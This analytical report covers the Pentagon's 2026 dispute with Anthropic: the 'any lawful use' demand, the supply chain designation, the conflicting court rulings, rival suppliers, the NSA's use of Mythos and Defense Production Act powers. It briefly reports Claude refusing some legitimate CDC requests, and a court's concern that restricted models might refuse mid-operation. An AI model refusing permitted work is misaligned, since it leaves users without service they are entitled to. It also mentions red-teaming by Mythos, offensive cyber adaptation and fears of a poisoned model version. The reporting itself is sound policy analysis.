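Anthropic had a long lead on classified networks until its contract broke down in early 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that relying solely on one model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. He told reporters that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other suppliers, and that Palantir's Maven work had moved months before (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A federal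 appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic later that month (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

Eight companies signed agreements covering classified networks in May 2026. Three of them train leading general-purpose models. These are OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February. A fourth, Reflection, is a young company that develops models with published weights. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and NVIDIA mainly contribute computing. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which Federal News Network explains hold information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7 networks, which are for more sensitive work.

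Most military users use these models on unclassified systems. In its May announcement, the War Department said that over 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its general AI portal, in five months. Google, which had walked away from Maven, has become an everyday supplier to the armed forces through the portal, where Gemini was available before its main rivals. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that Grok and ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, and Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, adds that ChatGPT had gone through months of security testing.

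The number of users is a poor measure of dependence, though. The department also said GenAI.mil users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, but one official told Vincent that they could not build agents on it. The same official paid for Claude at home and could use it to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Some of the use reflects orders from superiors more than what the tools can do. Another official, for example, refused to look at work that staff had not run through AI at least once.

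OpenAI has published more of its terms than its rivals have. The Pentagon may use its models for "all lawful purposes", but only through the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI runs and updates. The company said it would not supply models without safety training or put models on "edge devices", meaning machines in the field such as drones. The terms include three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. CDO Magazine (2026) notes that intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a separate contract.

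Little is public about the other suppliers' terms beyond the Pentagon's phrase "lawful operational use". Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that one of the companies, unnamed, said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. This is too little evidence to conclude that Google or SpaceX accepted the same terms as OpenAI.

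### Mythos at the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks. It has reportedly used Anthropic's most advanced models since at least April 2026, even though it is part of the Defense Department, which blacklisted Anthropic. Anthropic had released the first of these models, Mythos Preview, to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model's ability to attack computer systems too dangerous for wider release. Two people told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the NSA was one of those organisations, and one said that use was spreading within the department.

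The government sought access to Anthropic's Mythos even while officials were fighting the company. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security. A chip shortage also seems to have mattered. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, relaying a New York Times story from May, reports that intelligence agencies lacked enough of NVIDIA's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Mythos could run on older chips, which supposedly made it the only quick option for the NSA's classified networks.

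The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved the arrangement, according to the same report. The contract, then nearly complete, would bar the model from processing Americans' data and omit the phrase "any lawful use". If the final version kept those terms, one part of the Defense Department accepted roughly the kind of limit that another part had punished Anthropic for seeking.

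The NSA's use of Mythos is much less certain. The Financial Times reported in June that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, adapting the model for offensive cyber operations. According to TechSpot's summary of that report, nobody had established whether the engineers helped with live operations, and the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the story. The evidence for defensive use is somewhat better. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. An official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a red-team exercise, an authorised attack on one's own networks to find weaknesses. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) recounts both versions.

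Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June, when a Commerce Department export order unrelated to the contract dispute made Anthropic withdraw its newest models. Some analysts may have kept earlier versions under older arrangements. Moon (2026) reports in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that by 27 June the government had allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to selected organisations.

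### Were the developers responding to rivals?

If fear of falling behind a competitor drove these moves, we would expect a developer to have moved soon after a competitor did and to have given reasons related to competition. Dates alone can mislead, because one government decision may prompt several companies to move at once. On 24 October 2024, for instance, President Biden ordered national security agencies to adopt frontier AI faster. Meta's announcement and Anthropic's deal with Palantir both followed within two weeks.

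| Move | What had just happened | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops its military ban, January 2024 | It had begun cyber work with DARPA | An existing customer |
| Meta opens Llama to defence users, November 2024 | News of Chinese military use, and Biden's order | Rivalry with China, and defence of open models |
| Anthropic joins Palantir and AWS, November 2024 | Biden's order | Government demand |
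| Google drops its weapons pledge, February 2025 | OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had loosened their rules, and Trump had taken office | Rivalry, mixed with politics |
| Four Pentagon contracts, July 2025 | The Pentagon had turned to commercial models | The buyer's wish for several suppliers |
| OpenAI enters classified networks, February 2026 | The Pentagon was breaking with Anthropic | An opening left by a rival |
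| The NSA uses Mythos, April 2026 | Anthropic had built an unusually strong cyber model | Government demand |

Anthropic cannot have negotiated its November deal in response to Meta's announcement, which came only three days earlier. Google's policy change was more plausibly a response to competitors, since its main competitors had already loosened their rules and it gave competition as a reason. But Google cited competition between countries, which is a more respectable reason to give than competition between companies, and it had returned to defence contracting years earlier.

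OpenAI's classified agreement is the clearest case of a developer responding to another company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal was "definitely rushed", and OpenAI clearly stood to gain from replacing Anthropic. But OpenAI had agreed on 6 February to expand its work, three weeks before the final amendment. The break with Anthropic probably sped up a move OpenAI was already making.

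The change from Biden to Trump helps explain the tougher terms that the Pentagon later demanded, and it is consistent with Google's announcement, which came two weeks after Trump's inauguration. It cannot explain developers' moves toward military work in 2024, when Biden was still president.

Wars are harder to rule out as a cause of the policy changes. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the war in Gaza began in October 2023, both before the changes. OpenAI's work with Anduril fits the lesson armies drew from Ukraine about cheap drones. These wars do much less to explain why the Pentagon wanted chatbots for logistics and paperwork. The 2026 war with Iran came too late to influence policies in 2024 or 2025.

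The stigma of military work has fallen, or at least staff have less power to impose it. Google dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after protests against its cloud contract with Israel. Daily AI Bites, an anonymous website and so a weak source, reports that more than 600 Google employees asked the company to reject its 2026 Pentagon deal, and that it went ahead. In 2018, when Google was roughly half the size, about 4,000 employees signed a petition against its military work. Less stigma makes it easier for a developer to take military work, but doesn't give it a reason to. The decline in stigma may also be partly a result of competition, since each developer that takes military work makes it look less unusual for the next.

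Commercial need also explains part of developers' move toward military work. On the day xAI announced its Pentagon contract, it put its products on sale to the wider federal government, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). A new company with few large customers could reasonably want the contract to show other customers, whatever its rivals were doing.

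Developers' moves toward military work are best compared with the behaviour of technology companies that were under little pressure from a frontier race. Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir sold to the military throughout the years when Google had qualms about it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) begins its history of Silicon Valley's remaking of defence contracting with a Pentagon dinner for defence executives in 1993. If companies outside the race were at least as willing to supply the military, most of the developers' early moves look like a return to normal business after an unusual refusal.

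Competition better explains what happened from 2026 onwards, partly because the Pentagon organised it. Michael wants several models available at once because, he says, the leader changes "every month". He said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than both. He had a strong incentive to praise the replacements, but suppliers do face pressure when users can compare their models side by side. A developer that offers the military an old or more restricted model now risks losing those users to a competitor already on the same network.

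## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic lost its place as the main AI supplier on the Pentagon's classified networks after it refused to drop two restrictions on the use of Claude. By January 2026 its rules for defence users allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software would choose and attack targets without a person deciding. The government responded with a ban that extended far beyond the military, and two federal courts have since disagreed about how much of the government's response was legal.

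### The demand for "any lawful use"

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two.

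On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy in a memorandum on AI strategy, which ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract through which the department buys AI services. Its section on responsible AI included the line "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The memorandum also said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. That sentence is good evidence that fear of losing a race influenced the policy. But a defence ministry with no serious rival might also dislike suppliers' restrictions, so the department may have adopted the policy even without a race.

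Under such a clause, only the law limits what the military may do with a model, and the military's own lawyers are the first to judge what the law allows. A supplier that thinks the law is out of date cannot rely on the contract for stricter limits.

### What each side wanted

Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, exchanged emails and draft contract terms from December 2025 to March 2026. The government later filed the emails in court.

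Amodei argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, which he wrote "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans". Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of small records, too many for its staff to read in full, but a model could read them all and write a profile of each person. A promise to obey the law did not address this objection, because Anthropic was worried about surveillance that the law permitted.

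He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where mistakes could be so grave. On 15 January he wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. Better models could eventually remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

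Michael wanted Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". He seems to have been most troubled by how exceptions would work. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two bans. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, since the alternative was a ban with no exceptions. Michael later described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond its usage rules. Still, no commander would want to call a supplier during an attack, so the offer was bound to alarm the Pentagon.

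### From the deadline to the designation

On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Hegseth said nothing about the models being insecure. He nevertheless gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and from other agencies. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

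Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and said that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He also said that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

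Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, the Treasury removed it within a week, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

Michael set out the formal reasons afterwards, in a four-page risk memorandum on Monday 2 March that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat." Hegseth signed the designation the next day. But on the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days from 5 March, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks.

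Michael probably did not expect sabotage from a company he was about to sign a contract with. The designation looks more like pressure or punishment, although he could have thought that a signed contract would remove most of the danger.

### Why there were two cases

Congress wrote supply chain risk law mainly to guard against spies and saboteurs. Lawfare, a website about national security law, traces the older of the two statutes to a breach in which a foreign intelligence service got into classified military networks through malware on a USB drive. Just Security explains that the statute lets the secretary override normal contracting rules to protect the most sensitive military systems. It does not let him bar a company from working with other agencies, or from private business with defence contractors that has nothing to do with those systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District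 of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* noted that the government had never before applied the designation to a domestic company.

Hegseth's determination relied on two statutes with similar but not identical wording.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
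| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Acts it covers | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026 | The Pentagon won on 25 September 2026 |

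Under the 2018 Act, challenges go directly to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit and must be filed within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The older statute has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged the designation made under it in a district court in San Francisco, its home city, together with the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online. It filed both cases on 9 March. Two sets of judges would therefore consider much the same facts, and neither could decide the whole dispute.

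### Judge Lin's rulings for Anthropic

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the district court suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under § 3252. Her injunction still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and move to another supplier by lawful means. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on every main claim except its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for some agencies that had taken no final action against the company.

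Lin found that Anthropic's conduct didn't fit the statute. Section 3252 concerns an adversary who might secretly damage a system, whereas Anthropic had openly stated the terms on which it would sell. The Pentagon argued that a company so hostile might turn to sabotage if it didn't get its way, but Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that Anthropic's stubborn bargaining might lead to sabotage.

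The technical evidence also went against the government. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic showed with uncontradicted evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems. Updating Claude requires installing a whole new model, which the department and its cloud suppliers test first. The government then changed its argument, saying that its real fear was a "poisoned" future version. Lin pointed out that many suppliers could attempt that with an update, so the danger was not specific to Anthropic.

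The department also failed to follow required procedures. The law requires the secretary to determine that milder measures would not work, and to explain why to Congress. Hegseth asserted that they would not work but gave no explanation. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply. She cited a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier, in which the judges required the same for Hesai, a company the Pentagon had put on a list of Chinese military companies.

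Lin's most important finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael's memorandum listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not accept this, because the department had accepted the restrictions for two years, cleared the company for top secret work and never mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

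Trump and Hegseth more or less said that speech influenced the decision, which is very strong evidence that it did. It is less certain that a quiet refusal would have been safe, because at the February meeting Hegseth tied his threat to the contract terms. Anthropic could presumably have avoided the designation that week by accepting them.

The broadest part of Hegseth's announcement forbade military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed him to do this.

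### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit favoured the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case went on. It said a suspension would involve "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In the order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

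Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority in the decision of 25 September (No. 26-1049), and Katsas wrote the opinion. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes it at length. It was published by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. Katsas read the 2018 Act as not requiring bad intent. To "manipulate" a product meant only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to "deny" a use meant "to decline to grant or allow" it. The question was therefore "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Under this reading, a supplier that stops its model from doing something the military wants could be a supply chain risk even if it is loyal, honest and open about the restriction.

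The majority then found enough evidence for Hegseth's conclusion. It held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Katsas, quoted in Federal Times, wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. The majority deferred to the Pentagon on national security and rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

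Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute, concluding that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department finds unreasonable. That reading would seem to cover a mapping company whose software stops working when its licence runs out. The Act also requires the secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security, but this protects suppliers very little if judges defer to him on that finding too.

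Henderson seems to have the better reading. Judges often interpret a general word at the end of a list by the words before it, and "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". The phrase "any person" helps the Pentagon somewhat, because it shows the Act covers more than foreign enemies. But Americans can also commit sabotage, so the phrase doesn't settle whether the Act requires bad intent.

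The two courts also focused partly on different technical dangers. Lin showed that Anthropic had no remote switch. But developers also train restrictions into their models, and a refusal learned in training is stored in the model's weights, so it can occur without a remote switch. A similar problem arose in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic fixed the problem, and the Pentagon was using Claude Gov, a separate version for national security users. As Lin argued, testing before installation should catch most such refusals, though no test covers everything that might come up in a war.

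The wording of the statutes does not fully explain why the two courts disagreed. Both considered whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and whether it had given the company a fair process, and they reached opposite answers.

For now, both rulings stand. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its private dealings with defence contractors, while the appeals court's ruling keeps the company out of the Pentagon procurements that the 2018 Act covers. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the judges would probably agree to rehear it. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed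 rulings in favour of the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but they make a reversal realistic.

### Reliable supply and the freedom to refuse

The Pentagon documented its case poorly, but the case was serious. An armed force plans its operations around the tools it expects to have, and a tool that fails partway through an operation can get people killed. The danger is greater with AI than with most equipment because nobody can tell from a model's weights what it will refuse to do. The model may also be inside another company's product, where the Pentagon has no contract with the developer and may not know how heavily the product depends on the model. The government argued that its ordinary power to drop a supplier did not address this last problem.

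Another argument for the government's position is democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses the military but have no say over Anthropic's board. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeals case, argued that a company cannot expect to be embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". After the April order, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly said that the military needed "full access to Anthropic's models" if it built them into sensitive systems, as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported.

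The Pentagon's best evidence that Anthropic might interfere was an incident during a military operation. Michael said an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in the operation. It is unclear from the record whether the executive was worried about law, ethics or the model's ability to do the job. Anthropic took no action, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection. The executive's question is very weak evidence of a plan to withhold service, though a military planner could reasonably find it worrying.

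Anthropic's side can accept nearly all of this and still object to the penalty. If the Pentagon cannot rely on a supplier that insists on restrictions, it can buy from someone else, and Anthropic had offered to help it move. As Lawfare put it, "The government doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor." Extending the ban to civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated business did nothing to make military operations more reliable, and its main effect was to warn other companies that the same might happen to them.

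Such a warning can also make it harder for the military to find suppliers. Trade associations for government contractors told the district court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members feared similar treatment. A company that expects a disagreement over terms to end in a public denunciation may decide not to sell to the Pentagon. Developers also know their models' weaknesses better than anyone, and they are likely to disclose fewer of them to a department that punishes candour.

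I think both sides' cases are incomplete. The Pentagon's argument justifies demanding clear terms, testing models thoroughly and keeping a second supplier ready. It may even justify excluding Anthropic from systems where its restrictions could matter, but it does not justify the wider ban.

### How much the refusal cost

Replacing Claude took the Pentagon longer than the 180 days it had planned, even though it strongly wanted to switch and several other companies were willing to step in. Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities* described Claude as still deeply embedded in military work after the March injunction. In September, after the deadline had passed, about a tenth of the classified work still had to be moved, by Michael's estimate, and the department expected to finish by October.

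Accounts differ on how complete the break was. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. But the government's lawyers argued in California that the company had not suffered enough to need an injunction, partly because its federal contracts had not yet been terminated. Both could be true if the Pentagon ended its own contracts while civilian agencies kept theirs. Even if the Pentagon moved its ordinary classified work elsewhere, it would still have been using Anthropic's technology, since the NSA was using Mythos.

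Anthropic's financial losses are harder to measure. It told the district court that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns about the ban, and that a partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Its forecast of billions in lost revenue assumed that the full ban would stay in force. Federal Times reports that the designation has already cost Anthropic billions in lost business, but the district court's record better supports the forecast than the claim of past losses.

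Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. At that level, a loss of $2 billion would equal about eleven days' sales. The government cited Anthropic's growth in court as proof that the ban had done little harm. Lin gave the argument little weight, because she had suspended the ban after 27 days and most of the growth came later. The growth also doesn't measure how much more Anthropic would have earned without the dispute. But the designation under the 2018 Act remained in force throughout, so Anthropic could evidently withstand the narrower exclusion.

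Anthropic's rivals took the work on terms closer to the Pentagon's. OpenAI's amendment for classified networks is dated the same day as Trump's order, and other suppliers followed in May. In a memo to staff that day, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was not impartial, because Anthropic had just lost the customer to OpenAI.

OpenAI's deal also makes the Pentagon's stated fears less convincing. Two of OpenAI's red lines cover the subjects on which Anthropic had refused to compromise. OpenAI also keeps control of the safety software around its models, while Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. If officials were mainly afraid that a supplier would interfere from outside, OpenAI's deal gave them more reason to worry. They may have cared more about the principle that the law sets the limits. OpenAI accepted that principle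 and Anthropic did not, because it thought the law on surveillance was inadequate.

### What one refusal can show

The two rulings imply different risks for developers that refuse the Pentagon's terms. If Lin is right about the government's motives, Anthropic's public criticism did it more harm than the refusal itself, and a company that declined quietly might have lost only its Pentagon contract. Under the appeals court's ruling, a supplier's restrictions are enough to justify excluding it, even if it never criticizes the government publicly. That makes refusal riskier for the next developer, unless the full court reverses the decision.

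Anthropic was also unusually able to resist the government's pressure. It could spend millions on legal fees, its commercial business was growing fast, and other parts of the government badly wanted its model. A small developer that depended on federal sales might not have survived the 27 days before the injunction, and would have had good reason to accept the Pentagon's terms before the deadline. Anthropic's final losses are therefore a poor guide to what other developers would lose by refusing. The threat matters more to them than those losses do, because they have to decide before they know how the courts will rule.

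Anthropic kept its terms and lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon gained no new rights over Claude, but it got the terms it wanted from other developers. The outcome was not uniform across the department, because the NSA was reportedly prepared to accept limits on Mythos. A developer whose model nobody else can match may be able to refuse much more than one whose model is easy to replace.

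## Can a government force a developer to hand over or change its model?

Under current law, the US government can make a developer fill defence orders before other customers' orders, and it has a reasonable case for overriding a developer's contract terms. Its case for forcing a developer to retrain a model or hand over the weights is much weaker. Most of the legal argument concerns the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026. He never did, so no court has ruled on what the government can make an AI developer do under the Act.

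### The powers in the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act early in the Korean War to direct industry toward military production. Presidents have since used it for much besides weapons, including deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, views that breadth more favourably and argues that the Act could apply substantially to AI.

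Four of its powers matter most for a frontier model.

| Power | What the government can require | Track record |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | A company fills a defence order before its other orders | Routine, including for software |
| Compelled contracts | A capable company accepts a defence contract it does not want | Agencies read the power broadly, but it is largely untested |
| Allocation | Materials, services and facilities go to the users the president chooses, on his conditions | Metals in the Korean War and medical supplies in the pandemic, but little else |
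| Information gathering | A company reports on its business | President Biden used it on AI developers in 2023 |

Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, a $10,000 fine, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the risk of prison is serious for its executives. The Act also protects a company from damages if obeying an order makes it break other contracts.

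Biden's executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, points out that this precedent makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But the precedent does little to settle whether the government can force a developer to supply its model, which is a far heavier demand than reporting.

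The Act is also close to expiring. Most of its powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, and Congress extended them only to 11 December in a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed that law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress has let the Act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. During that lapse, agencies could not issue new contracts with priority ratings, but existing ones continued, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A developer that received a new order during a lapse could therefore challenge it on that ground, without raising the harder questions about AI.

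A bill in the House would extend the Act to 2031 and narrow the priority power. A House committee approved it 41 to 0. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that, under the bill, the president could use the power only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit may not constrain the president much, because he declares national emergencies himself.

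### Serve us first

If computing capacity were short, the Pentagon might want its requests to a model answered before those of banks and software companies. The government could rely on the text of the Act alone, which lets the president put defence contracts ahead of "any other contract or order". Rozenshtein calls this authority well established.

A developer's best reply to a priority order is to offer the earliest realistic delivery date, since the Commerce Department's regulations bar a company from promising a date it cannot meet. It can also insist on its usual price. A court fight is unlikely. The regulations give a company 15 working days to accept or reject an ordinary priority order, and an accepted order then goes ahead of other customers' orders.

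The Pentagon would gain priority access and nothing else. It would get the same model as everyone else, with the same restrictions.

### Drop the use restrictions

This was probably the demand behind Hegseth's threat. The government's best argument is that a contract term isn't part of the product. Removing the two bans would not change Claude's weights or abilities. The allocation power also lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary.

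Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. The regulations somewhat support this argument, because a company may normally reject an order from a buyer who won't accept its "regularly established terms of sale". Allocation also suits AI models poorly, since it is meant to share out scarce goods, and one customer's use of a model reduces only the computing time available to others.

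Both replies could fail. The Commerce Department can override the regulation, and Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for defence users, which makes those terms look less fixed, though it had never relaxed the two bans in dispute. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, told Rozenshtein's readers that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favours the government. That seems right, but only slightly, because the Supreme Court has grown sceptical of presidents who find sweeping powers in vague laws. In early 2026 it struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

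Disobeying the order is a crime, so a developer would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend it. Judges can do that within days. In the dispute over the supply chain designation, Anthropic got an injunction 17 days after it sued.

Even a short delay before a court ruling could matter, though. Anthropic could not enforce its limits inside the Pentagon's own systems, so an order lifting them would have taken effect at once. A later victory in court could not undo a surveillance search that the military had already run. The government would have a harder time with a developer like OpenAI, which operates its own safety software around its models, because lifting a restriction might require the developer to change the system as well as the contract.

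### Retrain the model

Some refusals are trained into the model's weights and remain there whatever the contract allows. To remove them, the government would have to make the developer do new work. Its best argument for requiring that work is that the Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, which could cover retraining a model.

The developer would say that a retrained model is a new product, and the regulations normally let a company refuse orders for items it does not supply or services it does not perform. James Baker, a former chief judge of the country's highest military appeals court, argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to make companies supply unfamiliar products. Federal emergency officials have taken the opposite view.

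Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) argue in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that safety training affects all of a model's behavior, so removing it produces a different and less predictable system. But they also describe Claude Gov, which Anthropic trained to have fewer restrictions for national security work. Officials could cite Claude Gov as proof that Anthropic already provides the service the government wants. Anthropic would have to answer that adjusting a model within limits it accepts is different from removing those limits.

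The closest precedents are two attempts to make Apple unlock iPhones. Both relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. In Brooklyn, a magistrate judge refused in February 2016 to make Apple help open a drug dealer's phone, on the grounds that Congress had chosen not to grant such a power. In California, another magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode of a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple estimated that this would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and it challenged the order. About six weeks after the order, the FBI dropped the case because someone else had helped it get into the phone.

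No appeals court decided either case. The government would start from a stronger position under the Defense Production Act, which expressly lets it compel production, than under the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in other laws. Still, the Brooklyn ruling shows how a judge might react to an order to build something that defeats the maker's own design. The California case ended once the government had another supplier and no longer needed Apple, just as the Pentagon eventually stopped needing Anthropic for most classified work.

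A developer could also argue that forced retraining violates the First Amendment, which generally bars the government from making people express views they reject. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that a company can express itself through some of the rules it uses to select and arrange other people's posts. A developer that writes principles for its model and trains the model to follow them might be making similar choices.

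Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of possible limits on AI development, conclude that the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They discuss *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about encryption software. Judges in that case treated source code, which programmers read, as expression, but the appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, which only instructs a machine. Weights resemble object code, since nobody reads them to learn what the developer thinks. The appeals court later withdrew its opinion, so it is not binding precedent.

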